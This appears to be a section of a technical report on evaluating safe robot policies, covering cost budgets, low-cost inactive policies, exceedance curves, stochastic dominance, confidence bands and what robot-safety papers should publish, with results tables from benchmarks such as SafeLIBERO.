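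In the navigation results above, VisionCBF has the lowest cost, 1.22, and also the lowest success rate, 24%. It is the only policy that counts as safe at budgets from 1.22 up to 1.44. ShieldVLA succeeds almost three times as often, and its mean cost is only 0.22 higher.

*SafeDojo* reports a larger gap. It tests seven methods on SafeLIBERO, where a robot arm moves household objects around obstacles. The obstacles are near the target object in Level I and further away, along the arm's path, in Level II. AEGIS, introduced in *VLSA* (2025), changes a policy's actions to keep the arm away from obstacles. *VLSA* argues for explicit limits of this kind because reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective. All the methods start from the OpenVLA-OFT policy. PPO trains it for reward alone, and WMPO and WoVR train it in imagined video without a safety constraint.

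The contact figures below are averages of the published results for 16 tasks per level. They count the steps in which the arm touches an obstacle, so they work like episode costs in Safety Gym.

| Method | Level I: contact steps | Level I: safe success | Level II: contact steps | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 10.6 | 53.3% | 11.2 | 49.6% |
| AEGIS | 10.8 | 28.5% | 4.6 | 30.5% |
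| WMPO | 15.4 | 44.9% | 14.9 | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 16.1 | 45.0% | 13.4 | 49.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.2 | 39.0% | 13.3 | 43.4% |
| PPO | 19.4 | 39.9% | 15.3 | 43.3% |
| WoVR | 20.2 | 37.6% | 10.0 | 44.0% |

AEGIS has the second-lowest mean cost on Level I and the lowest on Level II, but it ranks last by safe success on both. On Level II, it would be the only method to pass with a budget of 5 contact steps. On one Level I task, which requires placing a mug and a pudding, AEGIS never touched an obstacle and never completed the task. A shorter time limit may partly explain its low success. Its episodes on that task averaged exactly 500 steps, while SafeVLA's averaged 584 on another task in the same group.

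Inactivity can also mislead researchers who aren't ranking VLA policies. In a September 2026 study of vision-language signals, Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated vehicles with help from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. One environment, FormulaOne, is a walled race track with seven successive goals. In 1,000 evaluation episodes from 20 training runs, no car reached the first goal. Across six groups of runs, mean cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.978, so a lower cost mostly meant the car had moved less.

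That correlation rests on only six averages, and two groups account for much of it. Among the other four, the distances were similar (1.91 to 2.31 units), but the mean cost still varied by a factor of 2.5. Distance therefore can't explain every difference in cost, but unless the car gets round the track, there is no useful driving to assess against a cost budget.

On the hardest level of the study's driving simulator, the CLIP signals reduced the share of very costly episodes by 12.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes with no cost and a return below 20 rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that less active policies may explain part of the improvement. The average return still rose, from −653 to −468, so the change wouldn't have been visible from the average return alone.

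This problem is worse on demanding tasks, because an algorithm may find no useful behaviour within the budget. On the hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift, for example, the policies that stayed within the budget had returns of about zero.

A policy that often fails can still be active, though. In Lyu and colleagues' results, ACT has the lowest success rate and the highest cost. More than half of its failures are unsafe, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's. A policy is more likely to keep its cost low through inactivity when a method suppresses risky movement without finding another way to do the task.

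### Relating cost to completed tasks

An evaluator can set a minimum success rate alongside the budget, divide the total cost by the number of completed tasks, or average the cost over successful episodes only. All three account for task completion, but each can mislead. Here are five hypothetical policies, each with 100 episodes.

| Policy | Successes | Failures | Mean cost | Cost per completed task | Mean cost of successes |
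|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 5, costing 0 each | 95, costing 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 59, costing 1 each | 41, costing 1 each | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Average | 60, costing 2 each | 40, costing 2 each | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Busy | 100, costing 3 each | None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Erratic | 60, costing 0.5 each | 40, costing 20 each | 8.3 | 13.8 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 2 and a minimum success rate of 60%, only Average passes. The minimum removes Idle, as intended, but it also removes Careful, which has half Average's cost and one fewer success. The choice of minimum can be as arbitrary as the choice of budget.

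Busy ranks above Average on cost per completed task, although it exceeds the budget and incurs 300 points of cost in 100 episodes, compared with 200 for Average. That ranking makes sense if the robot has a fixed amount of work to finish and can keep trying. If it will make a fixed number of attempts, mean cost is a better measure of total harm. Idle ranks first on cost per completed task because its five successes incur no cost. The ratio is undefined for a policy that never succeeds, as with the FormulaOne cars.

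The mean cost of successful episodes ranks Erratic just behind Idle because it leaves out the 40 failures in which Erratic does almost all its damage. Real policies can also be unsafe when they fail. Fan and colleagues found that OpenVLA-7B, an older VLA policy, had the lowest rate of unsafe success on the tabletop benchmark, at 10.8% of episodes. But 22.6% of its episodes were unsafe, so more than half of the unsafe ones were failures. If success already requires zero violations, as in ShieldVLA's results, the mean cost of successful episodes is zero for every policy whose cost comes only from violations.

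These measures rank policies differently on SafeLIBERO. On Level I, AEGIS is second by mean cost but fourth by cost per completed task, at 33 contact steps to SafeDojo's 16. On Level II, AEGIS is first by both measures, at 14 contact steps per completed task to SafeDojo's 20, so inactivity alone doesn't explain its low cost there. Requiring a task success rate of at least 50% on Level II would exclude AEGIS and leave WoVR, which completes 50.1% of its tasks, with the lowest mean cost. Raising the minimum to 51% would also exclude WoVR and put SafeDojo first.

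Lyu and colleagues combine success and cost in another way. Each safe success earns a score of

$$e^{-\lambda C/T},$$

where *C* is the episode's cost, *T* is its length, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Every other episode scores zero, and the policy's overall score is the average. An idle policy therefore scores badly, and a successful one loses points for working close to hazards. But a robot that stands still gets the same zero as a robot that fails and breaks something. Lyu and colleagues treat this score as secondary and base their main analysis on the four outcome rates and the cumulative cost. The four rates keep those two failures apart, since standing still adds to safe failure and breaking something adds to unsafe failure.

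## Reporting the whole distribution of episode costs

The four outcome rates that Lyu and colleagues use separate episodes with no violation from those with at least one. An evaluator can set the threshold at any other cost too, and calculate the share of episodes whose cost exceeds 5, 25 or 100. Plotting that share against every budget gives an exceedance curve. One batch of episodes is enough to draw the curve, and readers can then look up whichever budget matters to them.

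### How to draw an exceedance curve

If *n* episodes have costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$, the height of the curve at budget *d* is

$$\hat{G}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[C_i > d],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the episode cost more than *d* and 0 otherwise. An episode that costs exactly 25 is within a budget of 25.

Suppose ten episodes cost 0, 0, 0, 3, 8, 15, 15, 27, 40 and 92. Seven of them cost more than 0, so the curve starts at 0.7. As the budget rises, the curve drops by 0.1 at each nonzero cost, except at 15, where two episodes tie and it drops by 0.2. It reaches zero at 92. At a budget of 25, it is 0.3 because three episodes cost more than that.

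The height at zero is always the share of episodes with any cost, and the area under the curve is the mean cost. To see why, give each episode a horizontal strip that is 1/*n* high and runs from zero to that episode's cost. Stacked with the longest at the bottom, the strips exactly fill the region under the curve, and their areas add up to

$$\int_0^\infty \hat{G}(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

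Here the area is 20, so the policy passes the mean-cost rule at 25 even though three episodes in ten exceed the budget.

The area to the right of the budget is the mean overspend, the average amount by which an episode exceeds the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero. In this example it is 8.4 at a budget of 25, whereas the violation score from the original Safety Gym paper would be zero, because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones in the average.

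### When the order of safety reverses

Policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of zero in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%, so its mean cost is 20. A's curve, which shows the fraction of episodes that exceed each budget, stays at 1 until the budget reaches 10 and then falls to zero. B's curve stays at 0.1 until the budget reaches 200.

| Budget | A: episodes within budget | B: episodes within budget | Safer by share of episodes | Mean-cost rule |
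|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 90% | B | Both fail |
| 15 | 100% | 90% | A | Only A passes |
| 25 | 100% | 90% | A | Both pass |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | Tie | Both pass |

The curves cross at 10, where the safety ranking of A and B reverses. The mean-cost rule can't show this reversal because A has the lower mean at every budget, so B never passes at a budget where A fails.

Policies much like these two exist. In *Circle2D*, a small test task, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden region. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained TRPO-Lagrangian on it with a cost limit of 5. On one level, the agent went straight through the forbidden region. Its mean cost was 9.00, and the costlier half of its episodes also averaged 9.00, which is possible only if each trained policy incurred practically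 the same cost in every episode, as A does.

OQ-SAC, a variant of soft actor-critic that Tetteh and Fleming trained with a penalty on high predicted costs, is a real counterpart of B. On the box-pushing task PointPush1, its mean cost was 20, and the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204 (an average known as the conditional value at risk). The worst tenth accounts for about 20 points of the mean, so the other nine tenths must have had almost no cost. The policy would pass a budget of 25. It also had a return of about zero, so it hardly pushed the box.

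To judge from the curve whether a policy is safe, an evaluator has to choose both a budget and the share of episodes that may exceed it. If that share is 5%, B passes only when the budget is at least 200. If it is 10%, B passes at every budget, even zero. A needs a budget of at least 10 in both cases. As with the mean-cost rule, raising the budget can never make a fixed policy fail. But a share-of-episodes rule is no less arbitrary than a mean-cost rule unless someone can justify both the budget and the share.

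### Stochastic dominance

The order of two policies is the same at every budget if their curves never cross. Policy *i* has first-order stochastic dominance over policy *j* if

$$G_i(d) \le G_j(d) \ \text{ for every } d,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one budget. *G* without the hat is the true curve, which an evaluator would get from unlimited episodes. If *i* dominates *j*, then at no budget does *j* have a larger share of episodes within it. Policy *i* also has the lower mean cost, because the area under its curve is smaller.

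A policy can have the lower mean without dominating, and a results table sometimes contains enough to prove it. On PointGoal1, CPO had a much lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (19 against 47), but Tetteh and Fleming also report that the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 for CPO and 110 for TRPO-Lagrangian. If each algorithm's averages describe a single policy, CPO's curve must be lower somewhere, because the area under it is smaller, and higher somewhere else, because its worst tenth has a higher average cost. So CPO exceeds some budgets, probably well above 25, more often than TRPO-Lagrangian does.

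Dominance in cost alone says nothing about usefulness, since no policy can beat an idle robot whose curve is zero everywhere.

### How many episodes a curve needs

A curve from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, named after the three statisticians who published it in 1956, limits how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_d\,\big|\hat{G}(d) - G(d)\big| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

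Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% confidence band that extends this far above and below the curve:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

| Independent episodes | Band | An evaluation with this many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.30 | DSRL, for each seed and budget |
| 100 | ±0.14 | Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, for each policy |
| 128 | ±0.12 | CRAX |
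| 1,000 | ±0.04 | *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, for each seed |

The band is valid whatever the shape of the distribution. It also covers all budgets at once, so a reader can choose a budget after seeing the curve without weakening the guarantee.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use bounds of this kind for robot arms that learn by imitating people. They need only a one-sided bound, because their concern is that a robot performs worse than it appeared to. The one-sided version of the inequality gives

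$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where α is the accepted chance of error. That is 0.11 for 128 episodes at 95% confidence, and they use a slightly tighter formula that helps most when episodes are few. To check it, they computed 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, each from 40 episodes, and compared them with a curve from 1,000 episodes. The 95% bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the task. Curves without a bound were too optimistic about half the time.

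The band is equally wide everywhere, so it gives loose limits on how often rare events occur. If none of 128 episodes costs more than 25, the one-sided band still allows the true share of episodes above 25 to be as high as 11%. An evaluator who chose 25 before the test could instead use an exact binomial limit, which is 2.3% here.

Comparing policies A and B shows the same weakness. With 128 episodes per policy, the bands easily separate them at a budget of 5, where their curves are 0.9 apart. At 25 the curves are only 0.1 apart, and bands that hold jointly for both policies would need around 1,000 episodes per policy to separate them. If the budget of 25 were fixed in advance, 128 episodes per policy would be more than enough. B would exceed 25 in about 13 episodes and A in none, and if the two were equally likely to exceed it, the chance that all 13 came from B would be less than 1 in 10,000.

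### Shared seeds

The inequality assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose an evaluator pools 100 episodes from each of ten training runs and uses the band for 1,000. Episodes from the same run share a policy, and if that policy is unusually reckless, all 100 of its episodes are likely to be costly. A rough guide to how many independent episodes the pool is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

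where *N* is the total number of episodes, *m* is the number per run and ρ is the correlation between two episodes from the same run. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 episodes are worth about 92, and the band widens from ±0.04 to ±0.14. If every episode of a run cost the same, they would be worth only ten, with a band of ±0.43. It is safer to draw a separate curve for each trained policy. To describe the algorithm as a whole, an evaluator can resample entire training runs.

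Evaluation seeds, which determine the layout of each test episode, cause a related problem. Tetteh and Fleming start test episode *i* with seed 1000 + *i*, so all their policies face the same layouts. The 100 episodes of one policy can still be independent. But pooling three policies gives 300 episodes on only 100 layouts, and if those layouts happen to be easy, all three policies benefit. With a deterministic policy and simulator, running a seed twice reproduces the episode.

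Testing two policies on the same layouts helps an evaluator compare them, because neither gets easier layouts by chance and their results can be compared layout by layout. Fan and colleagues fix their evaluation seeds for this reason. Their nine kitchen policies fall into two groups with different seeds, and they warn that comparisons between the groups are unpaired.

Trials on real robots can fail to be independent even when no seeds are involved. Vincent and colleagues cite testing until enough good results have come in and testing while the light changes at sunset. They advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before testing starts.

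### Performance profiles

Reinforcement learning researchers already use curves of this kind for scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend performance profiles, which they adapted from a method for comparing optimisation software. For *M* tasks with *N* training runs each, the profile is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

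the share of runs whose normalised score *x* is above τ. If scores can't be negative, the area under the profile is the mean score, as with costs, and the profile crosses a height of one half at the median. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) adopted these profiles and checks for stochastic dominance by looking for a method whose profile is consistently above another's.

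A high curve is good for scores and bad for costs, but that is not the only difference. In the main experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, on 26 Atari games, each score is already an average over 100 episodes. A profile of mean costs made the same way would show, for each budget, the share of training runs that fail the mean-cost rule. This second curve would be useful for judging an algorithm, but it would hide policy B's costly episodes, because every run of B would appear as a cost of about 20.

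Scores from different Atari games can be combined in one performance profile because researchers scale them so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. Episode costs have no such common scale, even between tasks with the same budget, so each task needs its own profile.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate their confidence bands differently, by resampling runs separately for each threshold. Each point of the curve has a 95% band, but the chance that the whole curve lies inside the bands is below 95%. A reader who searches the curve for the most interesting budget is therefore less protected against being misled by chance than with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band.

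They also publish every individual run and urge others to do so, which lets later researchers calculate statistics that the original paper left out.

### What robot-safety papers publish

Most of the results in this report are averages. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, report the mean cost over 128 evaluation episodes. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report more of the distribution of episode costs.

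*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots the episode costs of its policy next to those of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of robot policy for task success alone. The paper reports that its method eliminated episodes costing more than 10, and that its highest episode cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. A lower mean would not have shown this. But the policy's mean cost on the fetching task was 8.1, so if no episode cost more than 10, few could have had a low cost. The plot may therefore show mainly the easier tasks, which could be checked with a list of episode costs labelled by task.

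Zhang and colleagues also plot successful and failed episodes separately. FLaRe's costly episodes were more often failures, with a correlation between cost and success of −0.39. For SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18, with a *p*-value of 0.014. They describe SafeVLA's safety as largely decoupled from success because this *p*-value missed their 1% threshold, but the correlation would be significant at the more common 5% threshold.

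Tetteh and Fleming publish histograms of episode costs for two SAC-Lagrangian policies, with 200 episodes each. On the HalfCheetah running task, 85 episodes cost more than 250, which is ten times the budget. On PointButton1, six did. These fractions, 0.425 and 0.03, each give one point on the policy's exceedance curve. Each episode's cost is worth saving during the run, because it may not be recoverable later. The OmniSafe logs of some of the paper's training runs contained only mean costs, so Tetteh and Fleming could not calculate the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for those runs.

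Other papers report a rate as well as the mean. The two unsafe outcome rates from Lyu and colleagues add up to the share of episodes with any violation, which is 21% for OpenVLA-oft and 49% for ACT. Tayal and Nambi's success rate can't be converted into this share, because an unsuccessful episode may have been unsafe or may have failed harmlessly.

Fan and colleagues come closest to drawing a curve. They saved the signals from every time step, so they could rescore the same episodes with different limits on contact force. The share of unsafe episodes changed as follows.

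| Force limit | Tabletop tasks: unsafe episodes | Kitchen tasks: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 39% | 74% |
| 200 newtons (the default) | 22% | 51% |
| 500 newtons | 13% | 23% |

This is nearly an exceedance curve for force, except that some episodes are unsafe for other reasons, such as tilting an object too far. The paper concludes that rankings are stable under moderate changes to its limits, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. The top rank is less stable than that average suggests, because raising the force limit to 500 newtons either replaced the policy with the highest safety rate or left it tied with another in all five groups of tasks.

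The curves for two policies probably cross in their severity scores too. On the kitchen tasks, the policy π0 was unsafe in 55.9% of episodes and GR00T-N1.5 in 59.3%, but π0 had the higher average severity, 0.318 against 0.268. π0's curve therefore starts lower but has a larger area under it. The difference in the unsafe share is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could disappear with more episodes.

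### Someone still has to decide on deployment

A curve alone doesn't determine whether a robot is safe enough to use. An operator who reasonably wants a verdict can get one by choosing a budget and the share of episodes that may exceed it. These two numbers define a point on the chart, and a policy meets the operator's requirement if its curve, with an allowance for uncertainty, passes below that point.

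Suppose an operator allows up to 20% of episodes to cost more than 25 and wants 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit. With 128 episodes, the one-sided band adds 11 percentage points to the observed share of episodes over budget. Policy A passes easily, but B, which exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, has an upper bound of 21% and fails. With 1,000 episodes, the band adds only 4 points, and B passes. If the budget had been fixed in advance, B would have passed with 128 episodes under the exact binomial limit, which is about 16%.

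Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that if the upper bound has an error rate of δ, a policy that breaks the limit has at most a δ probability of passing such a test. It can pass only when the bound is below the true value. This guarantee applies to a single policy. An operator who tests five and deploys whichever looks best could have an error rate of up to 5δ, so each test would need δ = 1% to keep the total at 5%.

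Another operator can choose a different point and use the same data. The usual verdict at 25 is useful only to operators who want to limit average cost to 25. It may still be worth reporting for comparison with earlier papers, since readers can still apply the mean-cost rule when the curve is reported.

Like any re-scoring, a curve can't show what the algorithm would have learned if its designers had trained it for another budget.

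### Crossing curves give no single ranking

Agarwal and colleagues found that profiles often cross on benchmarks with many tasks. On Atari, for instance, the algorithm IQN seems better than Rainbow at scores of at least twice the human average and worse at lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues use summary numbers for finer comparisons, while Vincent and colleagues don't claim that either policy is preferable when the curves cross. But a leaderboard has to rank policies, and a benchmark that often leaves them unranked will frustrate its users.

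Some crossings disappear with one further assumption. First-order dominance means that *i* is at least as good as *j* under any measure of harm that never falls as cost rises. Suppose each extra point of cost also does at least as much harm as the one before. Any such measure is a weighted sum of overspends at different budgets, so it is enough to compare the mean overspend,

$$\int_d^\infty G(x)\,dx,$$

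at every budget *d*. If policy *i*'s is never higher than policy *j*'s, then *i* is at least as good under all these measures.

A's mean overspend is 10 when the budget is zero, and it falls to zero once the budget reaches 10. B's is 20 when the budget is zero and 17.5 when the budget is 25. A is therefore safer for anyone who accepts the assumption, even though B stays within a budget of 5 more often. The assumption allows for a threshold below which cost does no harm. It doesn't fit cases where harm levels off, such as when a robot has already broken a glass and keeps touching the pieces.

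CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian remain unranked. CPO has the lower overspend at a budget of zero, where overspend is just the mean cost, but the worst tenth of its episodes cost more, so its overspend must be higher at some larger budget. The choice between them depends on how much worse one very costly episode is than several mild ones. Ranking policies by mean cost means treating one episode costing 200 as exactly as bad as twenty costing 10. When the curves cross, a benchmark can report the range of budgets in which each policy exceeds the budget less often, such as below 10 for B and from 10 up to 200 for A.

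### A minimal report

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per evaluation episode, giving the task, training seed, evaluation seed, episode length, return, cost and whether the robot completed the task. Readers can then calculate any of the measures above and account for shared seeds. CRAX has eight algorithms, 24 combinations of task and level, and ten seeds for each. If each seed has 128 evaluation episodes, the file would have 245,760 rows and take up only a few megabytes.

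Episode totals let a reader change the budget, but not redefine cost or see how long each violation lasted. Eckel and colleagues measure duration by the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. Redefining cost or measuring duration requires a record of every time step, like the one that let Fan and colleagues change their force limit. Such a record is worth keeping where storage allows, but the episode file is the higher priority.

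The paper itself should show an exceedance curve for each task, with its band and the number of independent episodes behind it. It must also show return beside the curve, because a robot that does nothing may have a low curve. Tetteh and Fleming show why in a test on PointGoal1 that varied the number of hazards, with one training run per hazard count.

| Hazards | Episodes within budget of 25 | Mean return | Mean return of episodes within budget | Mean cost of the worst tenth |
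|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27.9 | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 94% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 62% | 27.3 | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 26.8 | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 63% | 6.8 | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The policy trained with two hazards has the most episodes within budget and the lowest return. With eight hazards, the episodes within budget have as high a return as the rest, so the robot can do the task safely but does so in only a third of episodes. A scatter plot of each episode's return against its cost can distinguish these cases, as can the mean return of the episodes within budget, but a single average return can't.

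Finally, the report should state the training budget and the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to 20% of the cost at which FLaRe's training settled, to avoid an arbitrary absolute value. For navigation that cost was 11.5982, and 20% of it is 2.32, the navigation budget that Tayal and Nambi list without explanation. Their fetching budget of 8.67 is likewise 20% of FLaRe's published mean cost of 43.364. The percentage is still a choice, and Zhang and colleagues tested it by also training at 10% and 50%. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, and the strictest slightly reduced the success rate.
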